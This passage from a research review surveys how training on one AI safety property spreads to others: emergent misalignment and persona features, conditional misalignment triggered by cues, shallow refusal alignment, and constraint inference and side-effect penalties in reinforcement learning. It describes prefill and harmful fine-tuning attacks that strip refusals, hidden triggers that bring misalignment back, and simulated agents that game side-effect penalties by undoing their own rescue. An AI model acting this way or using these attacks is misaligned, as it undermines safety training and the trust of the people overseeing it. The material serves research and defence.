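The covariance rule applies only to answers to the same prompt. When training also changes answers to other prompts, the direction of the change depends on how the two properties' shared parameters affect each property.

### One training step, two properties

The gradient of a cost is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how fast the cost rises as each parameter increases. Training lowers the cost by moving the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two costs, C₁ and C₂, and let η be the step size. A step that lowers cost 1 changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg₁, and its effect on the other cost is

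change in C₂ ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

The inner product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it for networks that learn several tasks at once. Training on one task helps the other if the inner product is positive and harms it if the inner product is negative, in which case the gradients conflict.

Suppose the purchasing agent had only two parameters, and its developers took one step of size 0.01 to reduce overspending:

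| Property | Gradient | Inner product with overspending | Change in violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending (trained) | (2, 1) | 5 | −5 points |
| Data leaks | (1, 2) | 4 | −4 points |
| Incomplete reports | (−2, 1) | −3 | +3 points |

The step lowers the first parameter by 0.02 and the second by 0.01. Both changes reduce leaks. For incomplete reports, the first change adds 4 points and the second removes 1. A property with the gradient (−1, 2) would stay the same, because the inner product of its gradient with the overspending gradient is zero.

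A violation rate is an average over prompts, and so is its gradient. With 1,000 prompts, g₁ · g₂ is an average over a million pairs, each combining the trained property's gradient on one prompt with the untrained property's gradient on the same or another prompt. The 1,000 pairs in which both prompts are the same roughly correspond to the covariance rule. The other 999,000 would all contribute zero if each prompt had its own parameters instead of sharing them.

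The formula holds for one small step, but gradients change during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested how well the first step predicts the rest. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and measured how much the probability of misaligned answers rose relative to aligned ones on unrelated prompts. The inner products at the first step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes that followed over as many as 375 steps.

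However, most of this success came from identifying prompts on which the model is easy to move in any direction. The first training step on ordinary chat data pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. The gradients were therefore better at predicting which prompts would get different answers after training than at predicting which data would do damage.

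Studies of ordinary tasks also suggest caution. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that conflicts between gradients during training were a poor guide to final performance. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on one subject at a time and compared the total parameter changes. The changes from reinforcement learning on different subjects were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity (the inner product rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) of about 0.00001. Even so, reinforcement learning on one subject raised scores on the others by 2.3 points on average. Imitation learning produced much more similar changes, with cosine similarities around 0.1 or higher in absolute value, and lowered the other scores by 5.1 points. Two perpendicular changes can both improve the same task because a large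 network has many ways to get better at it. To predict transfer, developers therefore need to compare a parameter change with the other property's gradient, not with the change that training on that property would have produced.

Even a correct inner product does not explain why two gradients agree. Overlap between the parts of the network involved does not fully explain it either. According to *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training transfers between languages only if the gradients agree within the shared parts.

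### Persona features

Researchers at OpenAI proposed that a model learns to represent kinds of characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning can strengthen one of them. Their evidence concerns activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and only a few are active at a time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this tool in four steps:

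1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of the language model GPT-4o.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, a technique known as steering, and kept the 10 features that caused the most misalignment without making answers incoherent.
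4. They interpreted these features by reading the texts that activated them most.

The most powerful feature, called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

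A feature that represents a reckless or malicious character could link many safety properties. Such characters are more likely to give bad medical advice, so when a model is trained on that advice, strengthening the feature makes every training example more probable at once. The model has also learned that these characters break laws and threaten people. All of these behaviours depend partly on the feature's direction, so their gradients have positive inner products.

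Safety training could do the reverse and weaken the feature. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After longer training, however, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so training in another domain reversed the broad misalignment more fully than the original habit of writing insecure code.

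Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Lowering a feature reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in some misaligned models. In three of the models, they tried randomly chosen features, which almost never caused coherent misalignment.

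Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave a model that had not yet been fine-tuned the same answers twice, attributed first to a reckless adviser and then to a cautious one, and recorded the difference in activations. Removing the directions given by this difference throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to play a bad adviser. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

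In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas raising a satire feature produced factual errors. A single feature is therefore too simple an explanation for all safety properties. The persona account instead predicts groups of properties that change together, and factual honesty may belong to a different group from obeying the law.

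A finding of "no change" may be premature. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misalignment tests still showed 0%. Misalignment appeared in the tests at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* offers a different explanation, in which bad behaviour spreads to prompts that the model already represents in a similar way to the training data. The researchers first recorded the original model's activations at the end of each training prompt and averaged them to get a central point μ. For a test prompt x with activations h(x), the distance is

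d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where cos is the cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or bad advice and had a judge model rate how evil its answers to 822 test prompts were, from 0 to 100.

Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the later pattern did not arise just because the nearby prompts were more provocative from the start.

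These figures make the prediction look more precise than it is for a single prompt. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three sets of bad advice, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may have left more room for harmful answers, but open-endedness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

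The paper presents several results as evidence against a general evil persona. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

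The researchers also told four original models to act evil. The average correlation with distance was then −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the models differed widely, with a correlation of +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. Olmo's correlation was almost the same as after fine-tuning, so the contrast between fine-tuning and playing an evil character doesn't hold for every model.

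Distance also does not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random characters to a question could change the evilness score greatly, but the correlation between that change and distance was only −0.06 to −0.12.

The two accounts differ on how much an untrained property should change when its test prompts are far from the training data. Under the persona account, it should change about as much as a nearby property if the same character traits affect both, whereas under the distance account it should barely change, however morally similar the two harms are. Fine-tuning could also combine the two effects by strengthening a persona mainly on nearby prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the features' activity over all their test prompts, so their main results can't rule this out.

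### When good examples teach a bad habit

Proximity can cause harm even if every training example is acceptable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on behaviour that is appropriate in one setting and tested them in another where it is not:

| Training data | Property tested | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
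|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Physical safety advice | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage was mostly limited to the matching property. After training on farm animals, for example, the models gave misaligned answers to at most 8.9% of privacy questions. The models trained on other subjects also serve as controls, showing that fine-tuning in general did not cause the large increases.

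The researchers had designed the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary is only part of the cause. The original models represented the two kinds of question similarly, and fine-tuning moved both representations in a similar direction. Adding general safety examples did not reliably protect privacy, even when they outnumbered the research-data examples four to one.

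A toxic persona doesn't easily explain this result, because nobody in the training data behaves badly. The result also suggests how safety training could cause compensatory failure even when training never rewards the new violation. For example, developers might train the purchasing agent to keep complete records for auditors and find that it also keeps customer data it should delete.

### General and category-specific signals of harm

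Transfer between kinds of harm may also depend on whether a model represents them with one signal or many. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 11 categories of harm, they wrote 100 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmful request was for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors, and the harmless one was for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes indoors.

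The average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests gave a harm vector v_c for each category c. Pairs drawn from all categories gave a general harm vector, v_g. The researchers then removed the general part from each category's vector:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u

where u is v_g scaled to length 1. What remains, r_c, is the category residual. In the layer where they calculated it, it has no component in the general direction.

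They added each residual to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and harassment and for adult content produced the most false alarms in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The residuals for the other five categories, including malware and fraud, had little effect, so they seem to represent mainly the topic. The order of the categories by effect was nearly the same across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

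This implies that transfer depends on which signal the model learns to connect to safe behaviour. If it learns to refuse whenever the general signal is strong, training on one category should make it safer on all the others. If it learns to respond to the harassment residual, its behaviour on fraud may not change. A model trained on harassment data could learn either response, but fraud data contain little besides the general signal, so extended training on fraud might transfer better to harassment than the reverse. Park and colleagues did not train the models, so this remains a prediction.

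However, the two kinds of signal interact, since most category residuals strengthened the general signal in later layers more than random directions did. Recognising harm also didn't guarantee refusal. In the Qwen model, the hate residual raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The illegal-activity residual raised judgements of harm by just 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1% of them. Training could therefore improve a model's recognition of many harms but change its answers to requests involving only some of them.

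### Safety in the first few words

A refusal can make many safety properties appear to improve together even if the model has changed very little. Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly affected the start of an answer in the models they studied. They compared each chat model with the base model it was made from. Given a harmful request and a harmful answer, the two models' predictions differed most for the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer and were much more alike after that.

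Starting the answer with a short refusal made even models without safety training look safe. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the Gemma-7B base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, harmful instructions rarely follow a refusal like this.

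Training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always starts with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it receives no penalty for what it would write there.

Shallow safety, which relies on the first few tokens of a response, protects against every harm that an opening refusal can prevent, and it can fail for all of them at once. When Qi and colleagues attacked chat models by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes affected the first tokens.

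Models that reason before they answer have a different weak point. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the last layers of such models favoured openings like "Okay" over "Sorry", whether or not the model eventually refused. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that an internal signal of refusal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, in poorly aligned reasoning models, but dropped little or not at all in better-aligned ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before it decides how to respond. In that model, the effect of training was spread over the assessment. Shallow safety therefore comes from particular training methods, and other methods can avoid it.

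### Bad behaviour that returns in familiar contexts

Training can also improve a property on standard tests but not in contexts that resemble earlier bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. They asked each model the usual test questions, then repeated them with a cue from the bad data. When the bad data was insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code.

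| Remedy | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Requests that say the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Later training on ordinary chats removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue, while mixing in ordinary chats mostly hid it. The teaching example used a different cue, a statement that the answer was for a class, which had almost no effect in GPT-4o (0.3%).

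The cues don't have to mention anything harmful. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

In a related remedy, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. This is meant to make the model less likely to adopt the behaviour by default. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on several sets of bad advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2%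 of the time without any instruction and 48.1% of the time with the original one.

The researchers also tried many other instructions and measured how closely the resulting activations matched those from training. The misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with this similarity and 0.67 with similarity in the text's meaning. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. They chose the layer that gave the best correlation, and they did not change the activations to test for a causal effect. Still, the result extends the distance account, because it suggests that a cue works by bringing the model's activations close to those from training.

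Conditional misalignment can also make safety transfer look broader than it is. Evaluators who use only standard prompts may conclude that training has improved an untrained property, when it has improved only in contexts unlike the bad data.

### Where the explanations disagree

No single mechanism accounts for all the results in earlier sections. The covariance rule can explain how longer medical answers gain points and lose quality on the same prompt, so the decline under rubric training doesn't require a shared persona. Beneficial-trait training improved many behaviours by very different amounts, which fits several persona features better than one. Transfer from harassment to chemical and biological requests was large but incomplete. A general harm signal or a habit of refusal could explain the transfer, and distance or category-specific signals could explain the remaining gap. Distance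 might also explain why Shen's agents followed the same rules less often in public services than in warehouse operations, though nobody has measured how those agents represent the tasks.

Training a helpful-only model to refuse harassment requests would help separate the two main accounts:

| Test after training | If training weakens a toxic persona | If training spreads by distance |
|---|---|---|
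| Requests about nerve agents | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| Harassment requests written as coding tasks | Large improvement | Smaller improvement than in ordinary wording |
| Harmless questions about difficult colleagues | Little change | More needless refusals |

The first test can't distinguish a weaker persona from a general habit of refusing, so researchers would also need to start some of the model's answers with "Sure, here is". If the improvement then disappeared, the model probably learned only how to begin a refusal. Researchers could also measure each prompt's distance before training and the change in persona features' activity afterwards, then compare how well the two measures predict the change in each property. The most informative prompts for testing the persona account would be distant ones on which the features' activity had clearly fallen.

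## Can missing constraints be inferred, stated later or covered by a general penalty?

Nobody can yet reliably predict which untrained properties will improve along with the trained ones, so developers may prefer to leave fewer untrained. The direct way is to write more constraints and train on all of them, but each new property needs its own check, and the policy may still violate some of the constraints.

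### Why a listed constraint can still lose out

When training combines several penalties, each step follows the weighted sum of the constraints' gradients. So if one constraint contributes little to that sum, violations of it can increase even though they are penalized.

The two-parameter purchasing agent from the previous section shows how. Its gradient was (2, 1) for overspending and (−2, 1) for incomplete reports. Suppose overspending has a weight of 1 and incomplete reports a weight of w. The combined gradient is (2 − 2w, 1 + w), and a step of size η has these effects:

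change in overspending ≈ −η (5 − 3w)

change in incomplete reports ≈ −η (5w − 3)

The rates of overspending and incomplete reports both fall only if the weight w is between 0.6 and about 1.67. At w = 0.5, a step of 0.01 lowers overspending by 3.5 points but raises incomplete reports by 0.5 points. Gradients change during training, so a weight that works at the start may fail later. Each added constraint also adds another weight to balance.

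Zhou and colleagues had this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. They began with Recovery RL, in which a separate recovery policy takes over when danger looks likely. The recovery policy ignored obstacles when they gave collapsing a high weight, but with a low weight the robot tended to collapse in front of obstacles.

Their own method, Objective Suppression, adjusts the balance between the task and the constraints to the situation. Let Qᵢ be the predicted future violations of constraint i after an action. The method multiplies the learning signal from the task reward by exp(−κ Σ Qᵢ) and the signal from constraint i by wᵢQᵢ, so each constraint gains influence where its own violation is likely. The developer chooses κ and wᵢ. With κ = 3, the task keeps 74% of its influence when the predicted violations add up to 0.1,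 but only 5% when they add up to 1.

| Method | Robot: collisions | Robot: collapses | Robot: reward | Driving: collisions | Driving: lane departures | Driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 69.7 | 0.39 | 1,134 | 0.55 | 63.0 | 159 |
| Recovery RL | 6.5 | 0.42 | 1,280 | 0.24 | 33.4 | 125 |
| Recovery RL with Objective Suppression | 4.4 | 0.43 | 1,215 | 0.08 | 13.0 | 83 |

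Compared with Recovery RL alone, the robot had 33% fewer collisions and 5% less reward. In the driving simulator, both kinds of violation fell by more than half. Reward there fell by a third, a loss Zhou and colleagues call small, and a car that makes less progress has fewer chances to crash. Even so, collisions per unit of reward halved. On recordings of real driving, the collision rate improved by only 2%, while harsh braking improved by 38%.

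The robot results may also show a trade-off between the two constraints. With κ = 1, collisions fell further, to 2.9, but collapses rose to 0.54. Each setting had only five training runs, so that rise could be chance.

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares the constraints' gradients. Two constraints are redundant if their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and conflicting if they point in nearly opposite ones. In one driving scene, staying in the lane and avoiding another car require almost the same correction, while keeping to a minimum speed requires a conflicting one. Adding up redundant constraints makes the policy too cautious because the same danger is counted twice. Conflicting constraints can leave the policy stuck at a poor compromise near where it started.

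Gradient shaping handles both problems by leaving some constraints out of each training step:

1. Shuffle the constraints and keep the first.
2. Go through the others in order, and keep each one that neither duplicates nor conflicts with any constraint kept so far.
3. Pick one of the kept constraints at random and use its gradient, scaled by the share of constraints kept.

The order changes at every step, so a constraint left out of one step can be included in the next. Yao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that earned reward for following a circle, with limits on leaving the area, moving too fast and moving too slowly. The table shows results averaged across four learning algorithms. "Worst cost" is the cost of the most-violated constraint divided by its limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

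| How each step treats the constraints | Car: reward | Car: worst cost | Drone: reward | Drone: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 22 | 2.94 | 312 | 1.75 |
| Most-violated constraint only | 5 | 2.73 | 314 | 1.70 |
| One constraint at random | 213 | 1.44 | 633 | 3.06 |
| Gradient shaping | 197 | 0.72 | 551 | 1.01 |

All four policies trained on all three constraints, but only the one using gradient shaping came close to satisfying them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simple average should also lead to the best policy in principle. The policy has difficulty getting there by learning from its own attempts. One weakness of their convergence guarantee is that its error bound grows with the number of constraints left out at each step.

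Both methods need a cost function for every property. Without one for data leaks, they have no gradient to shape or risk to predict for that property.

### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

People follow many rules they never write down. Someone making toast or washing dishes tries not to break plates, for example, and a household robot should do the same. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer such rules by looking for high-reward behaviour that experts could have chosen but did not.

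The method needs recordings of experts and the reward for each task. Write J(π, c) for the total cost that policy π runs up under a candidate constraint c, and π_E for the expert's policy. Training alternates between two steps:

- The inner step finds the policy with the highest reward that satisfies J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c). It may break the candidate constraint no more than the expert does.
- The outer step picks the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert, by maximising J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) over the policies found so far.

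Suppose a company's human buyers always deliver late rather than overspend or leak data. With no constraint, the inner step finds route A, express freight. The buyers never overspent on freight, so the outer step penalizes it. The inner step then switches to route B and trades the customer list for a discount. The buyers never did that either, so the next constraint covers both, and the learner ends up on route C, late delivery. The procedure finds the missing constraint by provoking the same switch from one violation to another that causes compensatory failure.

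One task rarely provides enough information to infer a constraint. If the buyers only ordered paper from one supplier, the rule "never use another supplier" would distinguish them from the learner just as well as a rule about customer data, but it would also make most other orders impossible. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a single constraint that fits experts on several tasks with different rewards.

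They demonstrated this in a simulated maze with ten tasks. A walking robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation, which the learner never observed. From a single task, the method inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Inferring ten separate constraints and combining them also failed. When the method used all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the maze, and the robot matched the experts' reward and violations. But the robot faced the same ten tasks the experts had demonstrated, so the experiment does not test the inferred walls on a new task.

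For new tasks, the paper offers a theoretical guarantee. Suppose there are M candidate constraints and each task lasts T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method can estimate how well every candidate separates learner from expert, to within an error of ε, if the number of demonstrated tasks K satisfies

K ≥ O(log(M / δ) × (2T)² / ε²)

where O(…) hides a constant factor. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and so does doubling their length. Adding candidates is cheap by comparison. With δ = 0.05, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the requirement by only about 70%. Given enough tasks, a policy that obeys the inferred constraint does nearly as well as the experts in both reward and safety.

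The guarantee is for the average over new tasks drawn from the same source as the demonstrated ones, and it assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates. Recovering that constraint exactly would take far more evidence. Under the paper's conditions, it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid of 100 squares with four moves.

Constraint inference also depends on whether the demonstrated tasks reward violations. If none of them rewards leaking data, the learner gains nothing by leaking, and the outer step has no leaks to correct. The inferred constraint may then allow leaks, which would become a problem once a new task rewarded them.

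An inferred constraint may also be valid only for the machine it was learned from. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), these methods tend to recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure itself. For a car approaching a wall, those states depend on how well it brakes, so a constraint learned from a sports car could let a loaded lorry get too close. The paper suggests learning constraints from features that do not depend on the machine's dynamics.

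Two 2025 papers extend the approach. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses Kim and colleagues' outer step to train a classifier that distinguishes the learner's states from the expert's. *ILCL* infers rules about the order of events and tests them in new, randomly generated environments.

### A test with human demonstrations

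Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) got mixed results from human demonstrations in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. For each of four simulated robot tasks, they recorded 40 demonstrations by people who controlled the robot from a keyboard and never violated a constraint. They compared two established constraint-inference methods, ICRL and VICRL, with their own method, SafeQIL, which lowers the estimated value of actions in states that look unlike the demonstrated ones instead of inferring a constraint.

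The table gives reward first and safety cost second. PPO is a standard algorithm, here without any constraints.

| Task | People | PPO | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 26.7 / 57 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 32.6 / 409 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press the right button | 14.1 / 0 | 11.7 / 432 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
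| Push a box to a goal | 7.5 / 0 | 0.7 / 239 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

On the first task, the inferred constraints made no clear difference to the robot's safety. VICRL and one of two versions of ICRL had costs of about 63, compared with 49 for SAC, an unconstrained algorithm. PPO, also unconstrained, is a fairer comparison because both methods build on it. Its costs under the same settings were 57 and 61, and these gaps are small given that each method had three training runs with a lot of variation between them.

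On the other tasks, VICRL greatly reduced costs, but on two of them its reward fell well below zero. This resembles the effect of the overcautious constraints that Kim and colleagues expect when constraints are inferred from a single task. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained a separate policy for each task, so their results don't show whether demonstrations of several tasks would have helped.

### Constraints stated in words

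Developers could also let users state a constraint when they need it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built an agent that reads a rule in English before each attempt. It moves around a grid and collects balls, boxes and keys. The rules concern lava, water and grass, and come in three kinds:

- A budget limits how often the agent may enter a kind of square, such as lava up to five times.
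- A relational rule sets a minimum distance, such as more than two steps from water.
- A sequential rule depends on the past, such as no walking on water after walking on grass.

The agent has two parts. An interpreter turns the sentence and the agent's view into a mask, which is a map of the forbidden squares, and predicts how many violations the rule allows. A policy network then chooses a move from the view, the mask and the number of violations still allowed. Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter on random walks for which they knew the correct masks. They then trained the policy, using the interpreter's masks to calculate penalties.

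Separating the two parts lets the task change while the rules stay the same. In one test, picking up a key went from earning 3 points to losing 3. The agent adapted to the new rewards without receiving any penalties, while the interpreter stayed fixed. In another test, the agent had to obey several rules at once, although it had trained on one at a time. The researchers added the masks together, with no further training. In both tests, the agent earned more reward with fewer violations than one that processed the text and the view in a single network.

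Adding masks avoids the need to train on every combination of constraints. It works because each rule forbids certain squares whatever the other rules are. It would not resolve a conflict, such as when the rules together forbid every square in a corridor.

These tests used new sentences, but the underlying rules came from the same set as in training. An interpreter that has learned only about lava, water and grass has no mask for a different kind of constraint, such as not breaking vases. The results therefore show transfer to new wordings, combinations and tasks only when the safety properties are already familiar from training.

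*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a more general version for systems that work with text. It defines a function that translates any written rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", into a cost for training. Safety then depends on the translation, which is a reason for caution given the low accuracy of the translations into formal planning languages described earlier. Somebody also still has to think of the rules, whether they are stated before training or later.

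### Penalising side effects in general

A general penalty discourages side effects without listing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a charge for changing the world, so that the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

at each step. Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline, and β sets the size of the charge. If β is moderate, an agent will walk around a vase to save it but still break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette is worth more than the charge.

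A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then every irreversible act carries the same maximum charge, and an agent that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) Σ_y max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

The sum covers all |S| possible states y, and reach(x, y) is the chance of ever getting from x to y under the best policy for doing so. (A discounted version also counts it as a loss if y takes longer to reach.)

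In one of the paper's gridworlds, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. In a hypothetical version with ten states, all reachable from the baseline, pushing the box to the right leaves nine reachable, so d = 0.1, while pushing it into the corner leaves four, so d = 0.6. If the safe route takes two extra moves and each loses 1 point, a penalty applied once makes that route worthwhile when β exceeds 2 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 4. In the paper's experiment, agents with relative reachability took the safe route, while agents with the simpler measure pushed the box into the corner.

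The penalty would penalize the purchasing agent for deleting records without a backup. It would also penalize leaking the customer list, but only if the state description includes who has a copy. The undiscounted version would not penalize an incomplete report, because the agent could always send a full one later. Legitimate payments are also hard to undo, so the penalty would discourage ordinary purchases.

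Relative reachability also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could teach the agent which states matter more. That would make the penalty more useful, but people would again have to specify some of what is harmful.

### How the wrong baseline creates a new failure

The penalty can itself cause harm if developers choose the wrong baseline. The starting state, a natural choice, counts every later change against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal, and leaving the sushi alone wouldn't slow it down. But once the customer eats, states with uneaten sushi become unreachable. The agent would be penalized for that loss, so it takes the sushi off the belt.

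An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in this test, where 1 means reaching the goal without interfering and 0 means taking the sushi. An agent penalized using relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0. This is a compensatory failure as defined here, because the penalty for side effects made the agent interfere with other people.

The obvious fix is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so there is no penalty. But this baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for the difference as long as the vase is safe. Agents with several versions of the penalty took the vase off, collected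 the reward and put the vase back on the belt. These agents scored 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the world with | Failure in the gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stops the customer from eating |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoes its own rescue of the vase |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Neither |

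The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed harm, the method also simulates what would happen next if the agent did nothing more. Without this simulation, it would miss the harm of putting a vase on the belt, because the vase is still intact just after the agent puts it there.

Even a baseline of inaction works only if doing nothing is safe. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash. Spilling coffee in the car would then not be penalized, because the car would be wrecked in the baseline anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but developers would have to define something similar for every task.

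*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables and penalises changes in the others relative to their starting values. Krakovna and colleagues' result suggests that such an agent would also interfere with changes in those other variables that it didn't cause.

### Keeping options open until the objective is known

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. It gives the agent a set of n auxiliary objectives, which can be random, and discourages actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

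R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) Σᵢ |Uᵢ(s, a) − Uᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Uᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still earn under objective i after taking action a, and "nothing" means skipping one action. The absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this method, explains that penalizing both gives the agent less reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities.

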